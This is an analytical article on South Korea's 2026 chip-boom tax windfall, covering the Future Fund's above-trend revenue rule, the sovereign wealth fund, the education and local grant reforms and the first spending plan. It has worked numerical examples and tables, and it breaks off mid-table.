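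The fund therefore starts with shares and very little cash. A vice minister said in January that the government could not immediately turn the shares paid as tax into cash, so dividends would provide most of the initial money for investment, according to Asia Business Daily. If 20 trillion won in shares paid dividends of 3 percent a year, the fund would have 600 billion won to invest annually, less than one six-hundredth of what Samsung alone wants to spend in Gwangju.

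The wealth fund will belong to the Korea Investment Corporation (KIC), a state company that manages part of the country's foreign exchange reserves. KIC has mostly invested abroad in foreign currencies, and only for financial returns. The government needs to amend the law governing KIC before KIC can invest in Korean companies in won. A committee will set the broad direction, and KIC's board will review and approve each investment.

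The finance ministry describes the wealth fund as "ultralong-term patient" capital. It will have no deadline for selling its holdings and repaying investors, so it can wait many years for a young technology to become profitable. Private equity funds usually have to sell within about a decade. The ministry also hopes that foreign investors will invest in Korean companies alongside the fund. In the 2050s, when the National Pension Service is expected to start selling large amounts of assets to pay pensions, the fund could buy some of those assets and soften the fall in prices.

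The fund will buy shares directly, vote at shareholders' meetings and help protect companies from hostile takeovers. This last aim can conflict with earning a return. A takeover bid usually offers shareholders more than the market price, and a fund that refuses it to keep a technology under Korean ownership gives up that gain. KIC's board will have to decide how much return to sacrifice for security, which the announcement did not specify.

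A third vehicle, the National Growth Fund, already existed. The Financial Services Commission, the country's financial regulator, launched it in December 2025 to provide 150 trillion won of financial support for high-tech industries over five years (*National Growth Fund Launched to Propel Reinvigoration of Korean Economy*, 2025). In June, 박 had argued that the wealth fund would need protection from political pressure and a role distinct from both the National Growth Fund and KIC's existing work.

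### How the two funds differ

The Future Fund will start about ten times as large as the wealth fund. More importantly, the Future Fund can spend its capital on public programs, while the wealth fund buys shares that it intends to keep.

| | Future Fund | Sovereign wealth fund |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry | Budget ministry | Finance ministry, through KIC |
| Initial size | 201.5 trillion won | 20 trillion won |
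| Source of money | Mainly above-trend revenue | Shares the government already owns |
| Purpose | Public programs, with a reserve for later years | Long-term stakes in strategic companies |
| Expected return | Economic growth and social benefits; investment income only on the reserve | Dividends, higher share prices and economic security |
| Parliamentary control | The National Assembly votes on the fund's plan each year | The National Assembly votes on KIC's law; KIC's board approves investments |

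A youth housing program may be worth its cost, but it will not pay money back into the Future Fund. If the boom ends, the fund can keep such programs going only from its reserve. The wealth fund can lose money on bad investments, but the returns from a successful investment can pay for the next. The National Assembly has more regular control over the Future Fund, where it would decide on public spending. A yearly vote on the wealth fund's investments in individual companies could expose that fund to the political pressure that 박 warned about.

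### Why two ministries wanted the revenue

The plan for the wealth fund is older than the surge in tax revenue. Koo presented it on 11 December 2025, shortly before his ministry split in two. He modeled it on Temasek, Singapore's state investment company, and Australia's Future Fund, according to Asia Business Daily's *Koo Yooncheol*. After the split, the finance ministry kept the project.

The chip boom gave the finance ministry a possible source of cash for a fund that had little. The ministry hoped to use the excess revenue as seed money, and 박 reported in June that estimates of this revenue were more than 20 trillion won, about the size of the planned fund. The ministry also wanted to create a separate Korea Future Investment Corporation and increase the fund to 100 trillion won by 2050, according to Asia Business Daily's *[Exclusive] Government to Establish 'Korea Future Investment Corporation'*.

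The budget ministry considered a wealth fund unsuitable because shares in chip and robot companies do not provide housing for young people or improve regional schools. A fiscal fund could save the revenue and still pay for such programs. The ministry would draft the fund's spending plan, as it does the budget.

On 5 July Kang chose the budget ministry's approach. By 16 July the finance ministry had scaled back its plan and intended to open an account inside KIC instead of creating a new corporation, as Kim (2026) reported in *KIC Kicks Off Plans for a Korean-Style Temasek*. Losing the chip revenue may have contributed, although using KIC also spared the government from setting up a new institution.

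The prime minister's office has staff who settle such conflicts between ministries. 김 and 김 (2026) found in *[단독] 162조 미래대응기금 '부처 갈등' 와중에… 국조실, 기획처와 협의 '0건'* that the office had no record of separate talks with the budget ministry about the Future Fund. The office said the budget ministry and the other responsible ministries had led the work. In late August an anonymous post on the finance ministry's internal message board attacked the Future Fund as a stopgap that would burden future generations, according to the business daily Hankyung.

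Under the 31 July plan, the wealth fund receives no chip tax revenue at the start. Some of its shares came from taxpayers who used them to pay inheritance and gift tax. The government said that it might later add surplus revenue from the chip industry and private donations, but it set no amount or date for either. Any chip revenue that went to the wealth fund would be unavailable to the Future Fund.

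## August 2026: the rule for deciding which revenue goes into the fund

On 21 August 2026 the budget ministry published its plan for the Future Fund. For almost seven weeks officials had spoken of "additional revenue" without explaining how to calculate it. The plan defined it as the amount by which domestic tax revenue in the next year's budget exceeds its long-term trend, according to Money Today's *'Fiscal Reservoir' New Future Response Fund Established* (2026). The trend follows the average annual growth of actual domestic tax receipts over the past ten years.

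The fund can also take in excess revenue, money left over when the government closes its yearly accounts, and the returns on its own investments. Above-trend revenue is by far the largest source. The Cabinet approved the fund with the 2027 budget plan on 1 September, and the government sent the fund's bill to the National Assembly two days later.

### Above-trend revenue and excess revenue

The ministry attributes above-trend revenue to structural change in the economy or to large swings such as an industrial supercycle. It attributes excess revenue to short-term shocks and forecasting errors, according to The Korea Times' *Korea to launch 'future fund' with 'windfall revenue' amid chip boom* (2026). These causes are not part of the calculation, which uses only the projection and the trend for above-trend revenue, and only the receipts and the forecast for excess revenue.

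A year can have excess revenue without above-trend revenue, or the reverse. In 2025 the government collected 373.9 trillion won in national taxes, 1.8 trillion more than its revised forecast, so the year had excess revenue. But the record, set in 2022, was 395.9 trillion, as 이 noted. Revenue in 2025 was therefore far below a trend that kept growing from 2022. If the forecast for 2027 proves exactly right, that year will have 158.5 trillion won in above-trend revenue and no excess revenue.

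The chip taxes of 2026 can reach the fund only as excess revenue, because the trend rule starts with the 2027 budget.

The distinction also has legal consequences. Under the National Finance Act, the government must first use excess revenue to pay the grants it owes local governments and schools, according to BizHanKook's *‘Surplus Tax Revenue’ or ‘Additional Tax Revenue’?* At least 30 percent of the remainder goes to a fund that pays off the cost of past financial rescues. Repaying national debt comes next, and only what is left can finance a supplementary budget. The act did not mention a Future Fund, and the opposition and some tax experts accused the government of using a new term to get around the law.

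Above-trend revenue avoids this sequence because it is part of the budget from the start. 이 reported in July that the government wanted to use the chip revenue without a supplementary budget, which the old term did not allow. Under the August plan, above-trend revenue finances the fund, while excess revenue can pay for a supplementary budget, debt repayment or a contribution to the fund. The government can therefore still choose how to use excess revenue but, at least on paper, not above-trend revenue.

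### The formula

With every amount in domestic tax revenue, the rule looks like this:

benchmark = revenue in the base year × (1 + *g*)^*n*

payment into the fund = projected revenue − benchmark, if projected revenue is higher

gap = benchmark − projected revenue, if projected revenue is lower

Here *g* is the average annual growth rate over the past ten years, and *n* is the number of years from the base year to the budget year. When there is a gap, the government may transfer money from the fund back to the general account.

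Reports differed on which taxes count. Jun (2026), in *Gov't to channel semiconductor tax windfall into Future Fund*, described the benchmark as growth in national tax revenue, which would include customs duties and the special tax for rural development. Money Today said the measure was domestic taxes, as did Business Standard's *South Korea plans chip windfall fund to back youth, AI investment* (2026), a Reuters report based on the ministry's press release. Coverage of the September budget plan also refers to domestic taxes, so Jun's wording is probably imprecise, in which case revenue from the rural tax doesn't count. Using domestic taxes also lets the government subtract the fund's share before it calculates the local government grant, a change it proposed on the same day.

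To illustrate the rule, suppose trend revenue is 300 in the base year and grows by 5 percent a year. Actual revenue jumps to 450 in year one, returns to the trend in year two and falls to 320 in year three.

| Year | Benchmark | Revenue | Into the fund | Out of the fund | Left for the general account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 315 | 450 | 135 | | 315 |
| 2 | 331 | 331 | | | 331 |
| 3 | 347 | 320 | | 27 | 347 |

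Revenue falls by 29 percent between year one and year three, but the general account still gets 5 percent more each year. The fund has 108 at the end, not counting investment returns or spending on programs.

### When money can leave the fund

The last transfer in the example is at the government's discretion. Jun reported that the government "could" draw on the fund when revenue falls below the benchmark. The government's bill allows the fund to transfer money to other accounts and funds for fiscal stability. In October the National Assembly still had to consider under what circumstances it should do so, according to 김 (2026), in *200조 넘보는 미래기금…‘쌓는 법’은 있는데 ‘쓰는 곳’은[Deep Spot]*.

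Withdrawals do not depend on a gap either. The government planned to use the reserve without a supplementary budget "when policy needs arise," according to Financial News' *53 Trillion Won for Youth Housing and Regional Growth* (2026). It already intended to use 12.5 trillion won from the fund to issue fewer bonds in 2027, a year with revenue far above the benchmark. In the example, the government could draw 27, 60 or nothing in year three, and it could start drawing in year one.

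Without this freedom, the government would have to wait for revenue to fall below the benchmark and would help too late. Tax revenue can hold up for months after an economy begins to shrink, especially when companies pay tax on the previous year's profits, as the chipmakers do every March. But with no fixed trigger, the government can also spend the reserve in good years and have little left for bad ones. Staff who reviewed the bill for the National Assembly's finance committee warned that the fund's revenue was unstable and the government's discretion large, 권 reported.

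### The estimate for 2027

In September the government put above-trend revenue for 2027 at 158.5 trillion won, or about $115 billion at the August exchange rate. That is 27 percent of the national tax revenue it forecast for the year. Some reports instead gave 162.3 trillion won, which was the size of the whole fund in the September proposal. Deposits from special accounts made up part of the difference, according to 임. The National Assembly Budget Office, which makes its own forecasts, put above-trend revenue for 2027 at 167.8 trillion won.

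Money Today, Reuters and Jun did not report the base year, which is needed to check these figures. A few days before the announcement, The Asia Business Daily's *Will the Future Response Fund Exceed 100 Trillion Won* set out a likely method. It put the average growth of domestic taxes at 6.1 percent a year over both ten and twenty years. Applying that rate to the 368 trillion won of domestic taxes in the 2026 supplementary budget gives a benchmark of 390 trillion won for 2027. The newspaper assumed that national tax revenue would be at least 500 trillion won, with 90 to 95 percent coming from domestic taxes, and estimated above-trend revenue at 60 to 85 trillion won. The official figure two weeks later was almost twice the upper estimate.

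A higher revenue forecast explains most of the difference, but probably not all of it. According to the September estimates, taxes outside the domestic category will bring in about 54 trillion won in 2026. If they bring in the same amount in 2027, domestic taxes will account for about 530 trillion of the 584.4 trillion won forecast. Subtracting 158.5 trillion leaves a benchmark of roughly 372 trillion, well below the newspaper's 390 trillion.

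Two years of 6.1 percent growth from the receipts of 2025, the last complete year, would give a total close to a benchmark of 372 trillion. Using 2025 would also fit the ministry's reference to actual receipts. The match is good evidence that 2025 is the base year, but the calculation uses rounded totals and an assumption about the smaller taxes.

The following estimates keep the 530 trillion won of revenue and the growth rate, and change only the starting point. For 2022 and 2025, domestic taxes are assumed to have made up about 89 percent of national taxes, the same share as in the 2026 supplementary budget.

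| Starting point | Domestic taxes at that point (trillion won) | Benchmark for 2027 (trillion won) | Above-trend revenue in 2027 (trillion won) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receipts of 2022 | 351 | 472 | 58 |
| Receipts of 2025 | 331 | 373 | 157 |
| Supplementary budget of April 2026 | 368 | 390 | 140 |
| Finance ministry estimate of September 2026 | 424 | 450 | 80 |

The choice of starting year can thus change the payment by about 100 trillion won even if tax revenue stays the same. Starting in 2025 produces the largest payment of the four because revenue had not yet recovered from its collapse in 2023. Part of what the ministry calls above-trend revenue is therefore a return to the earlier path. But 2022 was a record year, so a benchmark that starts there is probably too high.

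A low benchmark also leaves less for the rest of the budget. The domestic taxes available outside the fund in 2027 would be 372 trillion won, only 1 percent more than in the April 2026 budget and 12 percent less than the finance ministry's September forecast for 2026. The government would save a great deal of revenue while still borrowing to pay for ordinary spending.

### How a boom changes the benchmark

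If the ministry always uses the last complete year as the base, the boom would soon raise the benchmark. Receipts from 2026 would become the base for the 2028 budget, and receipts from 2027 the base for the 2029 budget.

Suppose domestic tax revenue reaches 530 trillion won in 2027 and stays there. With annual growth of 6.1 percent built into the benchmark, revenue would be about 157 trillion won above it in 2027, 52 trillion above it in 2028 and 67 trillion below it in 2029. The government could then justify a withdrawal by pointing to weak revenue, even though it would be collecting 60 percent more than in 2025. The National Assembly Budget Office expects no above-trend revenue in 2029 or 2030, which fits this pattern, though a fall in chip profits would have the same effect.

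The growth rate rises as well, because domestic tax revenue is on course to grow by about 28 percent in 2026. Replacing a year of ordinary growth with a year like that raises a simple ten-year average by about 2 percentage points. This would raise the benchmark for 2028 by another 20 trillion won, to almost 500 trillion.

How long the effect lasts depends on the type of average. In the invented example, revenue grows by 50 percent in year one and falls by 26 percent in year two, which brings it back to the trend. If revenue grew by 5 percent in each of the eight years before that, the simple average of the ten annual rates is more than 6 percent. A compound average, which depends only on revenue at the start and end of the decade, is still 5 percent. With a simple average, a boom followed by a bust would leave the benchmark growing too fast for years.

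The ministry could prevent all this by fixing the base year and the growth rate in advance. But if AI permanently raised the chipmakers' profits, a fixed benchmark would send the additional taxes to the fund every year, no matter how badly schools or hospitals needed the money. If the benchmark instead moved with revenue, a lasting gain would gradually go to the general account. But the benchmark should move slowly, and resetting it to the latest receipts each year would move it too fast.

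### What a forecast error does

The payment into the fund depends on revenue that the government has not yet collected. Because the benchmark is fixed, any forecast error changes above-trend revenue by the full amount. If domestic taxes come in 5 percent below the forecast of 530 trillion won, the shortfall will be 26.5 trillion won, or 17 percent of the planned payment. A shortfall as large as the one in 2023 would remove more than a third of the payment.

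The 158.5 trillion won results from a revised forecast. The government had earlier expected 412 trillion won in national taxes for 2027, including around 370 trillion in domestic taxes, which would have left almost nothing above the benchmark.

In the invented example, suppose the government forecasts 450 for year one and moves 135 into the fund, but collects only 400. That leaves 265 in the general account, 50 less than the benchmark. The government then has to bring 50 back from the fund, borrow it or cut spending. The error does little harm if the government brings the money back before the fund spends it on programs.

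The government has more choice when its forecast is too low. If it forecasts 400 and collects 450, the rule puts 85 into the fund. The 50 above the forecast is excess revenue, which the government can save or spend, subject to the legal sequence.

Lee Sang-min, a researcher at the Center for Fiscal Reform, argued in late August that the fund would reward bad forecasts. He called excess revenue "a forecasting failure" and warned that officials could underestimate revenue on purpose to build up a fund outside the main budget, according to Financial News' *Criticism of the Future Response Fund as a "slush fund"* (2026).

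His argument is weak in boom years, because an accurate forecast puts everything above the benchmark into the fund anyway. It is stronger in ordinary years. If the benchmark is 315 and the government forecasts 305 but collects 315, revenue is not above trend, but it exceeds the forecast by 10. Some of that 10 can go into the fund instead of the general account. The temptation to forecast low is reduced because the finance ministry makes the revenue forecasts and the budget ministry runs the fund, but both answer to the same president.

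### The budget ministry's case for the rule

The ministry argues that the rule serves to steady the budget and increase investment in growth. The government expected tax revenue in 2027 to be about 200 trillion won higher than in the original 2026 budget. It did not want to spend all of the increase in one year and described the fund as a "fiscal reservoir," according to 이 (2026), in *최소 160조원대 ‘거대’ 미래대응기금 신설… “재정 저수지로 활용할 것” [2027년 예산안]*. Vice Minister Jo Yong-beom compared the fund to a dam, because the general account cannot hold money back for later years. When the People Power Party complained that the fund had no clearer purpose than the general account, Park Seong-hoon, who led the ministry's task force on the fund, did not deny the overlap and gave the same reason as Jo.

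The ministry argues for investing the money now because it believes the AI boom will decide which countries lead in new technologies. It called the extra revenue "valuable ammunition" in that competition. The budget minister, Park Hong-keun, argued in September that if the government used all the money to repay debt, it would have to borrow again for later investments, possibly at higher interest rates. A fund can also support a project for several years, even if tax revenue falls.

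Both purposes draw on the same money. If the government in the invented example spent 120 of the 135 on programs, it would have 15 left for a gap of 27. Park Myung-ho, an economist at Hongik University, supported both purposes at a forum in August but advised against using the revenue for welfare and other recurring spending. He preferred infrastructure, which needs only upkeep spending once it is built.

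The rule also limits the revenue that reaches the general account, but not government spending. Park Hong-keun said that after an expansion in 2026 and 2027, growth in total spending would slow to 9 percent, then 7 and then 5, according to Financial News' *Expansionary Fiscal Policy for 1–2 Years, Then a Gradual Slowdown* (2026). If the benchmark grows by 6.1 percent a year, spending will grow faster than the benchmark until its growth slows to 5 percent, and the government will have to cover the difference with other income, more borrowing or the fund itself.

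## August 2026: changes to school and local government funding

On 21 August 2026, the government proposed new formulas for the education and local government grants along with the rule for the fund. It later projected 158.5 trillion won in above-trend revenue for 2027. The old formulas would have sent about 40 percent of that to education offices (33 trillion) and local governments (30.5 trillion), leaving 95 trillion for a much smaller fund.

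After the reform, the division of an extra 100 trillion won depends on whether the revenue is above the fund's benchmark:

| Recipient | Old formulas (trillion won) | New formulas, above the benchmark | New formulas, below the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education offices | 20.79 | 0 | 0 |
| Local governments | 19.24 | 0 | 19.24 |
| Future Fund | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| General account, after grants | 59.97 | 0 | 80.76 |

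Education offices no longer get a direct share in either case. A chip boom can still raise their grant later, because the new formula depends on economic growth.

### The new education formula

The government dates the link between the education grant and domestic taxes to 1972, although the rate was lower then. The new formula starts from the previous year's grant and adjusts it for economic growth and the number of children. 이 (2026), in *3세 반까지 무상교육·보육 확대…새 산식 첫 교육교부금 78.9조*, reported that the change in the school-age population counts at 35 percent of its size. In simplified form:

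new grant = last year's grant × (1 + *g* + 0.35 × *p*), but at least last year's grant

Here *g* is the economy's average growth rate over three years in nominal terms, which include inflation, and *p* is the rate of change in the school-age population. According to The Korea Times, South Korea had 8.8 million people aged 3 to 17 in 2010 and 5.91 million in 2025. That is a decline of about 2.6 percent a year. At that pace, the population term lowers the grant's growth by 0.9 percentage points. With nominal growth of 5 percent, the grant would rise by about 4 percent a year and the amount per child by almost 7 percent.

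The budget minister, Park Hong-keun, argued that the old system gave schools more money for fewer children. He wrote on Facebook that the school-age population had dropped by 1.75 million in a decade while the grant had grown by about 40 trillion won, or 78 percent. Those last two figures imply a grant of about 91 trillion won, but the grant was about 76 trillion in July 2026, according to the headline of 최 and 김 (2026), *76兆 교육교부금 개편 격돌*. Growth of 78 percent to that level would be an increase of 33 trillion.

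The ministry also objected that the grant rose and fell with corporate tax. If nine-tenths of the 56.4 trillion won revenue shortfall of 2023 was in domestic taxes, the old formula cost education offices more than 10 trillion won that year, a loss the new formula would have prevented.

The education minister, Choi Kyo-jin, accepted the end of the fixed share, but in a phone call a week before the announcement he asked Park for a legal provision to keep the grant close to 20.79 percent of domestic taxes. He also wanted the Future Fund to pay for elementary and middle schools. Park refused, citing fiscal concerns, according to Lee (2026) in *Budget, education ministries clash over education grant reform*. Choi's guarantee would have preserved most of the old system and kept from the fund the revenue that the reform was meant to free. The announced plan promised only that the grant would not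 fall from one year to the next.

### What the guarantee is worth

When superintendents and civic groups demanded the return of the 20.79 percent share, Park answered that there would be "absolutely no reduction in the education budget for our children," Jun reported. Officials added that the Future Fund and the treasury would cover any drop in the grant, according to Edaily.

The education ministry's projections allow a comparison of the new formula with the old one. The table below applies the 20.79 percent share to two paths for domestic tax revenue. In the first, without the boom, revenue grows 6.1 percent a year from the fund's estimated 2027 benchmark of 372 trillion won. In the second, revenue stays at the roughly 530 trillion won expected for 2027.

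| Year | New formula, ministry projection (trillion won) | Old formula, no boom | Old formula, revenue stays at 530 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 78.9 | 77 | 110 |
| 2028 | 84.3 | 82 | 110 |
| 2029 | 90.1 | 87 | 110 |
| 2030 | 92.7 | 92 | 110 |
| Total | 346 | 339 | 441 |

The new formula gives schools slightly more than the old one would have given them without a boom, but they lose their share of the extra revenue from the boom. If revenue stays high, they lose about 31 trillion won in 2027 and 95 trillion over four years. If it stays high only through 2028 and then returns to the path expected without a boom, they lose about 54 trillion.

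The floor gives schools little extra protection. With the school-age population shrinking by 2.6 percent a year, the formula would produce a smaller grant only if nominal growth averaged less than about 0.9 percent over three years. The floor is also not adjusted for inflation, so a frozen grant would buy less each year. Tying the grant to economic growth protects schools more, because growth is far steadier than corporate tax revenue.

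Whether the grant falls in 2027 depends on which 2026 figure is used for comparison. The education ministry reported a 10.1 percent increase, from 71.7 trillion won in the original 2026 budget to 78.9 trillion. The supplementary budget had already raised the 2026 grant to about 76 trillion, and the increase from that level is less than 4 percent. Under the old law, excess revenue in 2026 would have entitled education offices to another 11.7 trillion won. If that amount is included, the grant falls from about 88 trillion to 78.9 trillion. Park's promise therefore holds when the 2027 grant is compared with the budgets the National Assembly had approved, but not when it is compared with what the old law would have paid.

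### Who receives the savings

The government said it would put the savings from the education reform into the fund's education and talent account, which pays for early childhood, higher and lifelong education. According to 박 (2026) in *초중고 몫 20조 회수해 대학·유치원에*, the government considered education spending too concentrated on kindergartens and schools. The article's headline put the amount to be redirected at 20 trillion won, but the article was published before the government raised its revenue forecast in September.

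Universities gain the most visibly. In the education ministry's 2027 budget plan, higher education spending rises 18.2 percent to 19.0 trillion won, and lifelong and vocational education spending rises 20.5 percent to 1.4 trillion won. The ministry planned to use the account for programs including grants to national universities outside Seoul, student work placements, and laboratories at private universities. The account's 527 billion won for early childhood equals the amount the ministry budgeted to reduce the number of children per daycare teacher.

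But most of the savings do not reach these programs in 2027. The final budget gives the education and talent account 9.0 trillion won, less than a third of the roughly 31 trillion that schools give up. The grant and the account together come to only about 17 percent of domestic taxes, although officials had denied in August that they were abandoning the 20.79 percent share, as 김 (2026) reported in *54년 만에 손보는 교육교부금…정부 "20.79% 포기 아니다"*. The government could still spend the fund's reserve on education later, but the reserve is also available to every other program.

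Elected superintendents also lose some control over the money. They decide how to use most of the education grant, but ministries design the account's programs and the National Assembly approves them.

### The superintendents' objections

The heads of 16 regional education offices asked the government to reconsider the reform, and teachers' groups also opposed it. They said schools needed money for basic academic support, AI education and better buildings even with fewer pupils. Cheon Ho-seong, the superintendent of North Jeolla, a largely rural province in the southwest, added that schools were taking on more work in meals, after-school care, emotional support and special education. He expected small rural schools to suffer first and feared more closures, which would speed up the decline of the regions the government wanted to revive, according to inews24.

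Cheon has a point about costs, because a school that goes from 40 pupils to 30 still needs its building and most of its teachers. The formula allows for this by counting only 35 percent of the population change, and if the projections hold, the total grant will keep growing. But a growing national total does not guarantee enough money for any particular school, and a province with many small schools could still come under financial pressure if its costs rise faster than its share of the grant.

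Cheon also called the fixed share a constitutional value, because Article 31 of the constitution protects the autonomy of education. But Article 31 does not set a share of tax revenue and leaves educational finance to ordinary law. The complaint that the government had not properly consulted education offices, teachers or parents was harder to answer. On 2 September superintendents protested that the government had drafted its 2027 budget as if the reform were already law, Edaily reported.

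At a parliamentary hearing on 14 October, supporters of the old system pointed to future needs, while critics said education offices could not even spend the money they had, according to 김 (2026) in *"미래 교육수요 감안" vs "배정된 예산도 못 써"*. A formula that pays out large sums whenever tax revenue jumps is likely to leave some money unspent. This is a good reason to make grants steadier, but not a basis for deciding how large they should be.

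### Two attempts at a compromise

On 3 November, Ko Min-jung and other members of the ruling Democratic Party on the education committee proposed a bill to keep education funding at effectively the same level as before, according to Edaily.

The superintendents' association offered to give up part of any large increase in the grant while keeping the 20.79 percent link. If the grant grew by more than 5 percent in a year, schools would give two-thirds of the growth beyond 5 percent to national investment. If it fell by more than 5 percent, the state would cover one-third of the loss beyond that point. On 11 November, 21 former superintendents urged the National Assembly to accept the plan, as 장 (2026) reported in *역대 교육감 21명 "교육재정 흔들지 말라"*. They also demanded the 11.7 trillion won due from 2026's excess revenue.

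Starting from a 2026 grant of about 76.5 trillion won, the plan would work roughly like this in 2027:

| Step | Amount (trillion won) |
|---|---|
| Grant at 20.79 percent of domestic taxes | 110 |
| Last year's grant plus 5 percent | 80 |
| Growth beyond 5 percent | 30 |
| Two-thirds for national investment | 20 |
| Left for schools | 90 |

Schools would have received about 11 trillion won more than under the government's formula, and the state could still have invested 20 trillion won of their share. The plan's weakness is that if domestic taxes fell by 20 percent in a bust, the state would cover only 5 percentage points of the drop and schools would lose the other 15.

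### The local government grant

Local governments keep their rate of 19.24 percent, but the government proposed to subtract the revenue set aside for the fund before applying that rate. For 2027, this would leave a base of around 372 trillion won, so the grant would be about 71.5 trillion won instead of 102 trillion.

Local governments have less protection than schools under this plan. Jun reported a guarantee against a fall only for the education grant. The base used to calculate the local government grant excludes the revenue above the benchmark that goes into the fund during a boom, and it shrinks when tax revenue falls, even if the fund sends money back to the general account. In the invented example used to explain the fund's rule, tax revenue falls from 331 in year two to 320 in year three. The fund can restore the general account to its benchmark of 347, but the local government grant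 still falls from 63.7 to 61.6. The government could avoid this by counting withdrawals from the fund as part of the base.

The fund's regions account returns some of the money, 9.8 trillion won in the final 2027 budget. But local governments can spend most of the grant on their own priorities, while the account pays for programs in the fund's plan. A city that needs to repair its water pipes cannot assume that the plan will cover the repairs.

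### What the National Assembly enacted

On 2 December, the National Assembly passed the amendment that ends the education grant's link to domestic taxes, the newspaper Busan Ilbo reported. The two main parties had agreed that day to pass the government's version along with the budget, despite protests from education groups, according to *교육계 반발 속… 교부금 55년 만에 내국세 연동 폐지 수순* (박, 2026). The superintendents' compromise and the attempt to guarantee the old level of funding therefore both failed.

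The education office of South Gyeongsang, a province in the southeast, put the 2027 grant at about 14.7 percent of domestic taxes. Its own 2027 budget is around 300 billion won higher than its initial 2026 budget, but 400 billion won lower than the final 2026 budget, which includes supplementary spending. The superintendent, Kwon Soon-ki, promised on 4 December to protect the money that schools need to operate. He and his office warned that wages, running costs and prices could still make things difficult in practice.

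Education offices also appear to have lost the 11.7 trillion won they claimed from 2026. 임 reported how the government would divide the year's 56.2 trillion won in excess revenue from domestic taxes: 10.8 trillion for the local government grant, 5 trillion to issue fewer bonds and up to 40.4 trillion for the Future Fund. These amounts add up to the full total, with nothing for education offices. The fund's share was subject to deductions for shortfalls in other accounts and funds, so a later payment to schools remains possible.

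There is only indirect evidence that the smaller base for the local government grant also became law. The government had planned a fund of 162.3 trillion won, including the full 158.5 trillion in above-trend revenue. Adding the 40.4 trillion from 2026 gives 202.7 trillion, close to the final 201.5 trillion. If local governments had kept their share of above-trend revenue, the fund would be about 30 trillion won smaller, so the final budget almost certainly uses the smaller base. Local governments still receive their full share of the excess revenue from 2026.

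## September 2026: the first spending plan

On 1 September 2026 the Cabinet approved a Future Fund of 162.3 trillion won as part of the 2027 budget plan. *AI·청년·지방·인재에 45.4조…'미래대응기금' 주요 사업은* (김, 2026) reports that the government wanted to spend 45.4 trillion won of this on programs in the first year. Most of the rest would stay in the reserve.

Under the budget ministry's plan of 21 August, the fund has one managing account and four program accounts. Financial News gave the amounts in the proposal:

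| Part of the fund | Amount (trillion won) |
|---|---|
| Youth account | 13.3 |
| Growth engines account | 14.2 |
| Regions account | 15.3 |
| Education and talent account | 10.1 |
| Money to reduce bond issuance | 12.5 |
| Reserve outside the program accounts | 96.9 |
| Total | 162.3 |

The program accounts total 52.9 trillion won because they hold 7.5 trillion in reserves of their own on top of the program spending. This is why reports disagreed about how much the government would save. Financial News' *Lee administration to set record 821 trillion won budget next year* (2026) put the reserves at 116.9 trillion won, which includes both the 7.5 trillion and the money for reducing bond issuance.

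### AI and strategic industries

The largest new program in the growth engines account was 4.7 trillion won for "frontier-level" AI, meaning models that can compete with the world's best. The money would pay for 10,000 graphics processing units (GPUs) to train and run AI models, as well as data and skilled workers, according to 김 (2026), in *총지출 820.9조원, 12.8% ↑…미래대응기금 162조원 신설*.

Most of the AI money was for computing. The fund budgeted 4.28 trillion won for its AI computing program, about twice what the government spent on it in 2026. That comes to 428 million won for each of the 10,000 GPUs, far more than one costs, so the program probably also covers servers, data center space or other computing services.

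Three smaller AI programs would receive a total of 850 billion won. Of that, 300 billion would go to developing AI models from the unwritten know-how of manufacturing workers, 300 billion to supporting the AI data center industry, and 250 billion to a program called "AI for All."

The account would also put 500 billion won into shares of KEPCO, the state-controlled electricity company, and 100 billion won into a water supply for the planned chip complex in the southwest. Buying shares gives KEPCO money without adding to its debt. Both items support the megaprojects, which the government had promised to help with electricity and water. Another 500 billion won would go to rescuing building projects in financial trouble, which has no obvious connection to AI.

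The president's office also wanted the fund to invest in seven strategic technologies, which the government groups under the name SEED, to prepare for a time when the country relies less on memory chips. The published totals cover the whole budget, so they do not give the fund's share. The government planned to spend 62.8 trillion won on future growth, but this covered the seven technologies along with small nuclear reactors, startups, entertainment and support for small businesses. In a speech on 2 November, President Lee gave a narrower figure of 13.8 trillion won for strategic technologies, but *Lee pitches future-oriented fund as he seeks parliamentary support for record-high budget* (Yi, 2026), which reported the speech, counted ten fields.

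*Gov't bets big on AI, chips for 2027 budget* (Jun, 2026) puts funding for the three megaprojects across the whole budget at 21.3 trillion won. This is more than the entire growth engines account, so a large part had to come from outside that account. A new special account for the chip industry would supply 2.6 trillion won.

### Regions, education and talent

The biggest new item in the regions account was 3.5 trillion won in grants for regional growth. Another 1.5 trillion would pay for multipurpose centers offering everyday services. Much smaller items included 15 billion won to support hotel construction and 20 billion to test AI in farming.

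The fund would also expand a rural basic income pilot, which pays residents of selected counties a regular sum. The pilot would grow from 17 counties to 35, and the central government would pay 50 percent of the cost instead of 40. Central government spending on it would rise from 234 billion won to 1.17 trillion. Local governments would have to pay a similar amount to cover the other half.

In the education and talent account, the education ministry planned programs worth 4.93 trillion won. Its budget statement, 교육부 (2026), lists the main ones:

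| Program | Amount (billion won) | Recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation at leading regional universities | 794 | National universities, with extra money for three of them |
| Future talent growth fund | 691 | 21 regional national universities |
| Laboratories and research facilities | 600 | About 40 private universities and colleges |
| Work placements | 465 | 60,000 students |
| Regional scholarships | 328 | 60,000 new students at national universities and 10,000 students at private ones |
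| AI courses for adults | 207 | About 20,000 people at 40 universities and colleges |
| Shared AI subscriptions | 20 | University students |

Students on a work placement would receive 2.3 million won a month, half from the government and half from the company, plus 100,000 won for expenses. The scholarships would cover full tuition for new students at regional national universities. The growth fund would let universities plan investments over several years, whereas ordinary grants cover only one year.

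Existing programs made up 2.02 trillion won of this 4.93 trillion won in spending, not counting an early childhood program that was partly new. At the same time, the ministry's special account for higher and lifelong education would shrink by 2.08 trillion won. The two amounts are close, so the fund was probably taking over programs from the special account. If the fund runs short of money, the government will have to move those programs back or cut them.

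The education and talent account also has its own source of income. The ministry said that 20.79 percent of domestic taxes, excluding the money that goes to the Future Fund, would still support education. The account would receive whatever the school grant does not use. But 20.79 percent of the estimated benchmark of 372 trillion won is about 77 trillion, less than the 78.9 trillion grant. On this estimate, the account would receive nothing from this source in 2027 and would depend on the chip boom like the others.

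### Payments to families and young people

In mid-September, 임 and 이 (2026), in *45조 미래대응기금, AI보다 현금지원에 1.6조 더 쏟았다*, added up seven programs that they classified as cash or direct support. The total was 7.04 trillion won, or 15.5 percent of the fund's program spending:

| Program | 2026 budget (billion won) | 2027 proposal (billion won) |
|---|---|---|
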